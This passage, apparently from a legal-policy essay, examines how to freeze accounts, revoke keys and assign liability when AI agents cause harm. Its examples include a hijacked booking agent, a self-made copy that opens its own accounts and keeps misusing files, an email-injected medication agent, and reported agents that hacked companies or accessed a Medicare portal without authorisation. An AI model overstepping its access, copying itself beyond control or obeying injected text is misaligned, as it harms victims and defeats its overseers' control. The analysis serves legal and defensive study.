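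Grouping AIs by shared goal, as Arbel and colleagues prefer, would produce a different list. The Lisbon instance and its copy are working for the fraudster, while the siblings are trying to pay hotels and have the wrong number. The fraudster's group therefore uses seven accounts, all harmful. Freezing those would leave open the four accounts from which the siblings are mistakenly paying a thief.

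### When a record is missing

The lineage row depends on a record of every copy, every transfer of a key and every reading of the hotel file. If the copy wasn't recorded, the two accounts it opened drop off the list. The two accounts whose keys the Lisbon instance passed on stay, because Calder's log still shows the instance reading those keys. The row becomes 12 frozen, 9 caught, 3 harmless and 2 missed, the same as the deployment's row.

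Losing the record of who read the hotel file would do more damage. Investigators would then have only the Lisbon instance and its copy, and the row would be 7, 7, 0 and 4. Delegation records often have gaps like this, so a bank that plans to freeze by lineage should expect worse results than complete records would give.

Payment records can sometimes connect the copy's accounts to Calder's, even if nobody recorded the copying. If the copy moved money from one of Calder's accounts into one of its own, the bank can follow the transfer without knowing that an AI was involved.

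### People on a list, and what they own

American law has several ways to freeze money, and they differ in what they apply to. The best-known applies to people and organisations named on a list published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. US persons must "block", or freeze, the property of those listed. A US firm that blocks property must report it within ten business days, according to a proposed rule for stablecoin issuers in the Federal Register (2026). OFAC can impose civil penalties on a firm even if it did not know it was dealing with a blocked person, which gives firms a reason to freeze in doubtful cases.

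OFAC's sanctions serve foreign policy and national security, so a hotel fraud would not ordinarily put anyone on its sanctions list. But its rules are the most developed attempt to decide how far a freeze should extend beyond the person named, and a court or legislature writing rules for agents would probably look at them first.

The freeze spreads first by ownership. Under the 50 percent rule, an entity counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named it. If two blocked people own 30 percent and 25 percent of a shipping company, a bank must freeze the company's accounts. If they own 30 and 15 percent, the rule doesn't apply. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) quotes OFAC's long-standing explanation that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control."

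This rule suits companies, which have shareholders, but it suits the copy badly, because the copy controls both accounts completely and owns nothing. If the fraudster were on the list and owned half of the company in whose name the copy opened its accounts, the rule would cover those accounts. If the copy had invented the company or used a stranger's name, there would be no shareholding to add up.

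### Proxies and new names

OFAC also lists parties for acting on another's behalf. A 2014 note on the legal commentary website JD Supra describes the sanctions list as naming those "owned or controlled by, or acting for or on behalf of" sanctioned countries. OFAC has to find and name a proxy to list it, whereas the 50 percent rule covers a company even if the company isn't listed.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) puts more weight on what happens to property in practice. Property stays blocked if the blocked person has given it up only on paper. One oligarch moved his private jet into a trust for his wife and went on flying in it. A drug trafficker put money in a bank account in his wife's name and continued to benefit from it. In a third case, which resembles what the copy did, a company on the sanctions list for drug trafficking reincorporated under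 a new name, with new nominal owners, and carried on the same business.

If OFAC concludes that a listed person still has an interest in property he transferred, it can act before it lists the new holder. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian businessman on the list, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and kept their money from moving through American banks, then later added the foundations to the list.

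The guidance lists warning signs such as a transfer with no clear business purpose, a transfer made around the time of a listing, or evasive answers about who is involved. None is decisive, and the guidance does not have the force of law. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50 percent rule, since OFAC had already treated an American trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though he didn't own half of it.

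An investigator could apply the same reasoning to the copy's accounts, which were opened during the fraud, have no business purpose, and hold money that came from Calder. If the fraudster were a blocked person and still controlled the money, it would stay blocked even if the accounts were in a new name. This reasoning fits the way copies behave much better than counting shares does.

But OFAC's method has to start from a blocked person, and a copy isn't a person, though it can be a proxy for one. FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, defines "person" in its regulations to include "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An A-corp would probably fit that definition, so an order could name it. An unregistered copy would not fit, and if nobody knows whom it is working for, the acting-for test can't connect it to a blocked person.

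### Blocking an address

Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins without knowing who owns them. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. Holders keep their coins at blockchain addresses, and anyone with an address's private key can send its coins elsewhere. The issuer controls the program that carries out these transfers and can set it to block a particular address.

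Under the definition in the GENIUS Act, a 2025 U.S. law, a "lawful order" can require an issuer to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of its coins. The order must specify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal, but the definition does not require it to name their owner.

In April 2026, FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules in the Federal Register that would require payment stablecoin issuers to block a sanctioned person's coins, even in trades between holders to which the issuer is not a party. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example of a lawful order, so the police need not wait for a conviction. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) observes that the agencies discuss blocking mainly in connection with sanctions but expect some court orders to reach trades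 between holders too.

The issuer often won't know who is behind an address. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that FinCEN and the banking regulators considered making issuers identify every holder but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible. Their June proposal would require identity checks only on customers the issuer deals with directly, so the checks would not cover agents that received their coins from other holders.

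Some of these rules are not yet final. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the OCC, a US banking regulator, issued its final rule in October, effective 18 January 2027, but that the sanctions and identification rules were still proposals in early November. However, issuers already block addresses, and US sanctions law already applies to issuers based in the United States.

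An address is easy to replace. The Federal Register recounts an allegation that the operators of Garantex, a sanctioned exchange, moved its working funds to a new address every day to escape firms that trace such payments. An agent could do this every few minutes. It could also exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin, which has no issuer that could be ordered to freeze it.

### A fork with no known owner

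If the copy's two accounts are stablecoin addresses and nobody has connected the copy to the fraudster, OFAC would need a name to make a listing and a shareholder to apply the 50 percent rule. OFAC does publish addresses, but the ones in its Houthi cases belonged to people or groups it had already identified.

An order to the issuer could still work. Blockchain transfers are public, so an investigator could trace the coins from Calder's accounts to the copy's addresses and ask a court to order the issuer to freeze the coins. If the copy used bank accounts instead, the name on file might be false, but an order could identify the accounts by number. In either case, the court would not have to decide which agent moved the money or whether the copy was the same agent as the Lisbon instance.

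The government can also sue the coins themselves. In November 2024 it brought a civil forfeiture case against more than $5.5 million in stablecoins that it linked to laundering drug money. The case title in the Federal Register names approximately 114,366 Tether coins from an account at the exchange Binance as the defendant. In February 2026 the court ordered the forfeiture by default judgment, which a court gives when nobody mounts a defence.

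This is the closest existing way to reach a forked copy with no known owner, since the copy could not appear in court anyway. Unlike a freeze, forfeiture takes the money permanently, and this case lasted over fourteen months. The precedent is also imperfect because the case title includes the last digits of a Binance user ID, so the exchange may have known who held the account, whereas a copy that keeps its own private key has no account at an exchange.

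Orders against coins and accounts can reach a fork's money only if someone has already traced that money to the fork. They don't cover accounts the fork opens later.

### Freezing, revoking and stopping

A freeze also leaves the agent free to do anything that requires no money. The hijacked copy could keep sending travellers' passports to a fake hotel even if every account in the lineage were frozen. To stop this, Calder would need to cut off the copy's access to the files or shut it down.

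Revoking a credential makes it useless to everyone who has it. If one payment key opens all twelve of the deployment's accounts and Calder revokes it, the Lisbon instance, the siblings and the copy all lose access at once. Calder's finance director could still log in and pay for a stranded group's hotel, which she couldn't do if the bank had frozen the accounts. Revocation is therefore usually less disruptive than a freeze for accounts a firm controls. It can target the whole deployment when copies share a key, or a single instance when each copy has its own.

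Calder can't revoke the keys to the two accounts that the copy opened, because it never issued them. Those accounts need a freeze. A bank may also want to freeze Calder's own accounts if it suspects that someone at Calder is helping the fraudster, since that person could issue a new key.

Finer controls are possible. The issuer could revoke the certificates in an instance's ID, so that hotels and banks would refuse the Lisbon instance but accept other instances. Chan and colleagues also propose "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. A bank with such a channel could reject payments by Calder's agents and still accept payments by Calder's staff. Another proposal, rollbacks, would let a firm undo an agent's actions. A bank that could reverse a morning's transfers would have less need to freeze accounts.

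Stopping the computation means shutting down the process that runs an instance. This ends all of the instance's activity, financial or not, but anyone else with the keys to its accounts can still empty them. The measure is appropriate for an instance and any of its copies that investigators can find. Halting every copy of a model makes sense only when the weights themselves are dangerous. If a copy runs on a rented server, the hosting firm has to stop it, because Calder can't.

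Few firms are ready to stop an agent quickly. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. Only 11 per cent said they automatically blocked an agent that acted outside its job. Another 38 per cent waited for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent only logged it. If Calder only logged such actions, the bank might notice the fraud before Calder did, and could respond only with the freeze.

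### Starting narrow or starting broad

The bank could freeze the Lisbon instance's three accounts first and add others as evidence came in, or freeze a larger group and release the harmless ones. The right choice depends on how much harm would come from freezing harmless accounts and how much from leaving harmful ones open.

Suppose that each harmful account left open loses £9,000 an hour, and that each harmless account frozen costs its owner £100 an hour in late payments and wasted time. Until somebody corrects the freeze, the hourly cost is:

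- £72,000 for the instance (8 × £9,000)
- £18,300 for the deployment (2 × £9,000 + 3 × £100)
- £20,100 for the principal (2 × £9,000 + 21 × £100)
- £998,900 for the model (9,989 × £100)
- £300 for the lineage with complete records (3 × £100).

The comparison between the instance and the deployment doesn't depend much on these sums. Freezing the deployment's accounts is cheaper than freezing the instance's whenever leaving a harmful account open costs more than half as much as freezing a harmless one. Freezing the model's accounts is cheaper than freezing the deployment's only if leaving a harmful account open costs nearly 5,000 times as much as freezing a harmless one. A £9,000 theft is far below that ratio, though an attack on a payment system might reach it.

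Real losses build up unevenly. A thief can empty an account in one transfer, while a frozen company may lose little in the first hour but a great deal if the freeze lasts past payday. A narrow freeze also warns whoever controls the other accounts. When the Lisbon instance's payments start to fail, the copy has a reason to move its money before anyone finds it. These points favour a short freeze that starts on all the accounts at once.

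The stablecoin industry has seen complaints about both kinds of error. Hackers stole from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, converted the proceeds into USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, and moved it to another blockchain. Fortune (2026) reports that many customers blamed Circle for watching this happen without freezing the coins. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, reportedly said that a private company freezing users' funds at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary". Circle says it freezes funds only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to.

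Prosecutors in New York State have complained to US senators that Circle refused requests from law enforcement to freeze coins without a court order, according to ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists. A stablecoin transfer can take seconds, far less time than obtaining an order, so even a freeze that targets the right address may come after the coins have moved.

Waiting for a court does not guarantee a careful freeze either. In March 2026, Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to unrelated businesses, apparently because of a sealed civil case in New York. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that Circle unfroze one wallet, which held about $131,000 in USDC, the day after the freeze became public. Circle had reportedly unfrozen five by 28 March (Basu, 2026, *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC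 Wallet Freeze*).

Both reports rely on ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who called this possibly the most incompetent freeze he had seen. Circle had not commented when The Block's report appeared. Because the case is sealed, outsiders can't tell whether the court had good reason to include the wallets. A broad freeze can be narrowed within days, as this one was, but eleven businesses' wallets apparently remained frozen after the first five were released, and their owners couldn't read the accusation they had to answer.

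For a fraud like Calder's, the deployment is a sensible unit to start with. The bank would freeze the twelve accounts and any outside account that had received money from them without an obvious reason. An order listing those accounts by number would be specific enough for an issuer to follow. An order against "all accounts used by agents running this model" probably would not meet the GENIUS Act's requirement of reasonable particularity, even if someone could list them.

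Calder could then show the bank the histories of the siblings that had paid only real hotels, and the bank could release their three accounts once the false number was out of the file. For the other accounts, a court could allow specific payments, as OFAC does when it authorises dealings in blocked property. Travellers already in Lisbon would keep their rooms. The freeze should also expire on a fixed date unless the bank or the police can justify renewing it, because otherwise only the account holder has much reason to hurry.

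If the Lisbon instance had its own key, wrote nothing to the hotel file and made no copy of itself, the harm can't have spread and it is better to start with a narrow freeze. Calder can check the file in a few minutes. Ruling out a copy takes longer, because the instance could have made one on someone else's server without leaving a trace on Calder's.

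## Who bears responsibility under each unit

A freeze does not recover money already lost. Who bears that loss depends largely on where the fault was, so an argument about the unit of attribution is often also about who pays.

| Where the fault lies | Who is likely to pay | Usual rule | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Product liability: a defect in the product caused the damage | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
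| The deployment | The deployer | Negligence: the deployer failed to take reasonable care | It took reasonable care, or could not have foreseen this kind of harm |
| The instructions | The user who gave them | The user's own fault, or agency law | The agent went beyond its instructions |
| One instance alone | Possibly nobody | None that clearly fits | |

These rules vary between countries, and more than one can apply to the same loss. A contract can also determine who is responsible. For example, Calder's travellers can sue Calder for rooms it failed to provide, wherever the fault lay.

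### A defective model

Product liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. People who supply free and open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a firm that builds their software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

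Several of these rules suit the model as the unit of attribution. A court may find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already proved defective. The drafters gave life-sustaining medical devices as an example, and copies of a weights file are more alike than two pacemakers are. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can't reduce its liability because a third party exploited a weakness in the product, as a fraudster might by planting an instruction in an email.

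Suppose a software company builds the hospital's medication agent on the same model as Calder's, and hidden text in an email leads the agent to double a patient's dose. The patient could claim against the software company and against the model's developer, as the maker of a defective component. The developer would escape liability if it proved that the fault came from the agent's design, perhaps because the software company let unsigned emails change prescriptions. The court would then have to decide whether the defect came from the model or the deployment.

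A deployer may face strict liability too. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which could cover Calder if it built its own booking agent. The definition also includes a firm that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the maker's control and then puts it to use, which a firm might do by fine-tuning a model.

Developers will probably rely heavily on the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't plead its own ignorance. The defence is hard to reconcile with the rule on unexpected behaviour. A developer could argue that nobody can detect a rare fault by inspecting the weights, but the patient could answer that everyone knew models behave unexpectedly and that more testing would have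 found this fault.

None of this would recover the £9,000 that Calder's agent sent to the fraudster. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property used exclusively for business and data used professionally are excluded. Calder is a company, and the travellers lost only money (pure economic loss), so neither can claim under it. The travellers whose passport scans went to a fake hotel lost privacy, which the directive doesn't cover either, though they may have a claim under data protection law.

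### Which national laws were ready

The directive is addressed to governments, so a claimant generally needs a national law to use it against a private company. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to pass one. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

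Germany has since joined the first group. Its act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October and takes effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four countries therefore had laws ready for the deadline, and at least one was certain to miss it.

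Countries also differ on the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. A developer could therefore be liable for the same model weights in Finland but not in Germany.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market on or after 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two regimes will probably run side by side for about ten years. A model released in 2025 would normally fall under the 1985 directive. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update, so retraining an old model could bring it under the new rules even if the developer keeps its name.

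In Britain the change is only a proposal. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October about treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate. Meanwhile, British firms that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the EU rules.

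### Careless configuration and bad instructions

To win in negligence, a claimant has to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Calder would find the claim hard to defend if it had dropped its telephone rule, and much easier if it had kept it. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so the travellers would still do better to sue under their contracts.

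Srinivasan, who wrote as a master's student in law, describes AB 316, a California law in effect since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Calder therefore could not blame the agent, but the law creates no new liability, so a claimant would still need some ground for holding Calder responsible.

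When the instructions are at fault, the user's own conduct is usually enough to establish responsibility. If Calder's finance director tells the agent to pay a hotel with another client's money, a court can treat the agent as the means she used, much like a forged cheque.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a user gives a lawful instruction and the agent carries it out unlawfully. Under respondeat superior, employers are liable for many wrongs that employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend this rule to the users of AI agents. But O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong). An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so strictly it commits no torts. Unless courts stretch the rule, the claimant has to prove that the user did something wrong, such as giving the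 agent more access than the job required. The user's best defence is that the agent departed from its instructions in a way nobody had reason to expect.

### When only one instance went wrong

Sometimes none of these people is at fault. Suppose the model passed every reasonable test, Calder configured it carefully, and Calder's staff gave it a lawful instruction. One instance still tells a booking website that the Hotel Bela has closed, for reasons nobody can discover, and the hotel loses a week's trade.

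If the error had injured someone, product liability might still help, because a court can presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. One instance's failure would then be evidence of a defect in the model or the agent built on it. But the Hotel Bela is a company that has lost only money and has no contract with Calder, so it may have no one to sue.

The European Union directive lets governments compensate victims from a special fund when nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine whether the country needs a privately financed fund, according to A&O Shearman, though the request isn't binding. Such a fund would pay for damage caused by defective products, so it might not help the hotel. The hotel could at least sue an A-corp, though the A-corp might not have enough money to cover the hotel's loss.

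### Two tests involving Irregular

In 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked a company during testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular. A Gemini model also entered three companies' systems in a test by Irregular. In both cases, each party's role depends partly on who commissioned the test and who set it up.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
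| Meta's model | Meta | Irregular, if it configured the test as Meta says | Meta, if Irregular was testing on its behalf |
| Gemini | Google | Irregular, if it configured the test | Google, if it commissioned the test; otherwise Irregular |

Meta attributes the fault to the deployment, which would make Irregular responsible, and Meta has an interest in that conclusion. Even if Meta is right, the misconfiguration explains how the model could reach a real company, but not why it attacked. An investigator could run other models through the same faulty test. If most of them attacked, the configuration would look like the main cause. If only Meta's did, the model's weights would need closer examination.

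Under the common law, a firm that hires an independent contractor is liable for its own carelessness but usually not for the contractor's. The firm's own carelessness might include choosing an unsuitable tester or failing to ask how the tester would isolate the model. The hacked company could therefore sue both firms for negligence. A contract between Meta and Irregular could determine which of them ultimately pays the damages.

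The EU directive would not help the victims in either case, because they are companies. If the models were unreleased, the developers might also have a defence that they had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* describes the agents in OpenAI's Australian incidents as internal, so OpenAI was the developer, deployer and principal in this case.

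OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email in September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee. He accepted that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon also apologised for the breach.

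Kwon's specific admissions were about the delay. He called the incident accidental. An apology to parliament does not establish legal liability. OpenAI also said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review it had commissioned. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders can't check how the review explained the agent's behaviour.

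OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent got in without breaking any current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That reason is procedural, and no court has ruled on whether existing law covered the breach.

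Australian officials will consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue they did not know the computer was dangerous. Failure-to-prevent offences generally punish a company that lacked proper measures against wrongdoing on its behalf, so prosecutors need not prove that a director intended the wrong. In an AI case, they would not have to identify the instance responsible either.

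Everyone in this case agreed whose agent it was. The difficulty was finding a rule that the owner had broken, and choosing a different unit of attribution could not solve that problem.

### Agents from several firms

Cases with several owners raise the opposite problem, because there may be plenty of rules but no clear defendant. In an invented example, Calder's booking agent asks an agent run by another firm, Verity, whether a hotel's new bank account is valid. Verity's agent replies that it is, which means only that the account exists and is open. Tollgate's payment agent treats the reply as proof that the account belongs to the hotel and pays £60,000 to a fraudster, although each agent has done more or less what its maker intended.

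If a court finds all three firms liable, it can divide the loss in two main ways. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full amount from any one firm, which can then seek contributions from the others. The EU directive uses this rule for defective products. Under proportionate liability, each firm pays only its own share.

The difference matters when one firm can't pay. Suppose the court assigns half the fault to Calder, 30 per cent to Tollgate and 20 per cent to Verity, and Tollgate is bankrupt. With proportionate liability, the victims receive £42,000 (£30,000 from Calder and £12,000 from Verity). With joint and several liability, they can collect all £60,000 from Calder. Calder can then recover £12,000 from Verity, but bears the other £48,000 unless the court makes Verity cover part of Tollgate's share. Joint and several liability protects the victims, but it also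 encourages them to sue the richest firm, even if its share of the fault is small.

Either way, somebody has to establish what each agent contributed. Srinivasan objects that most liability proposals assume a single agent that has an identifiable developer and that a human has authorised to act. In a system like Calder's, the booking agent may have picked Verity's agent from a directory a second before using it. No human chose the combination, and Calder may not know that Verity was involved.

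The objection is strongest against older rules about component parts, which suit a car maker that selects its brakes months before assembly. Under those rules, a court would have to decide whether the booking agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose. The European Union directive partly answers the objection. A manufacturer does not become responsible for a component merely by making a connection technically possible, but a court judging whether a product is safe must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent built to recruit strangers' agents might therefore be defective if it relies too readily on their replies, even if its developer isn't responsible for those agents.

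Srinivasan notes that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A broad reading would bar all of them from using it, but each could still argue that another firm's agent was the cause. Without records of what passed between them, a court would have little basis for deciding which agent caused the harm.

Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. Legislators would then choose an allocation rule. One option is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the agent directing the others bears primary responsibility. Victims could then sue without first tracing the chain of handoffs, and that developer would have a reason to keep good logs. The presumption might also make the wrong firm liable. If Calder had instructed the agent to accept any "valid"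 account, the developer would have to prove that, perhaps from records that only Calder holds.

New German rules would help with that kind of proof in product liability cases. A court can order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even if nobody has sued them, according to A&O Shearman. If the defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal does not create that presumption. The power also helps little if nobody kept a log.

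### Duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when a principal orders them. *Agents Aren’t Agents* borrows their term "AI henchmen" for agents that would carry out such orders blindly.

O'Keefe concedes that, under current law, telling an AI to follow the law is like telling a cow or a rock to follow it. The proposal is therefore to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. A court could then hold that an agent had broken competition law in the same sense that a human can. Legislators could add rights later but would not have to.

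A less radical option is a legal fiction in which courts could treat an AI's act as illegal whenever the same act by a human would have been. O'Keefe accepts that this would be easier to introduce, but expects the comparison to become strained as agents do things no human can, such as delegating to copies of themselves or erasing their own memories. The fiction would also be useless for laws written only for AIs, since no human could break them.

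Giving AI agents actual legal duties would help fill the gap in respondeat superior. If the booking agent had a duty not to defraud hotels and broke it, a court could find that the agent had committed a tort and consider holding Calder liable for it. But a legislature could reach the same result by making firms liable for their agents as though the agents were employees. O'Keefe acknowledges this alternative and argues only that actual duties would be neater. Such duties are therefore easier to justify as a guide to how developers should build agents than as a way to compensate victims.

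It is unsettled which unit would carry the duties. O'Keefe mentions that courts may need a doctrine for deciding when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor, but does not supply one. The instance is the natural candidate for a duty to refuse, because it receives the order and has the context that determines whether the act is legal. A developer would train the habit of refusing into the model, though a careless firm might override it in a particular deployment.

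The choice would matter most for offences that depend on knowledge. Suppose a hotel chain tells the Vienna instance that the chain's bank account has not changed, and the instance notes this in Calder's shared file. The Lisbon instance, which has not reloaded the file, pays a fraudster who claims the account has changed. If each instance has its own duties, neither has knowingly paid a fraudster. If the deployment has the duties, a court could combine what its instances knew, as American courts have sometimes done with a company's employees, and find that Calder's agent knew the account was false. If the model has them, the court would also have to include whatever the hospital's copies knew, which Calder's agent had no means of learning.
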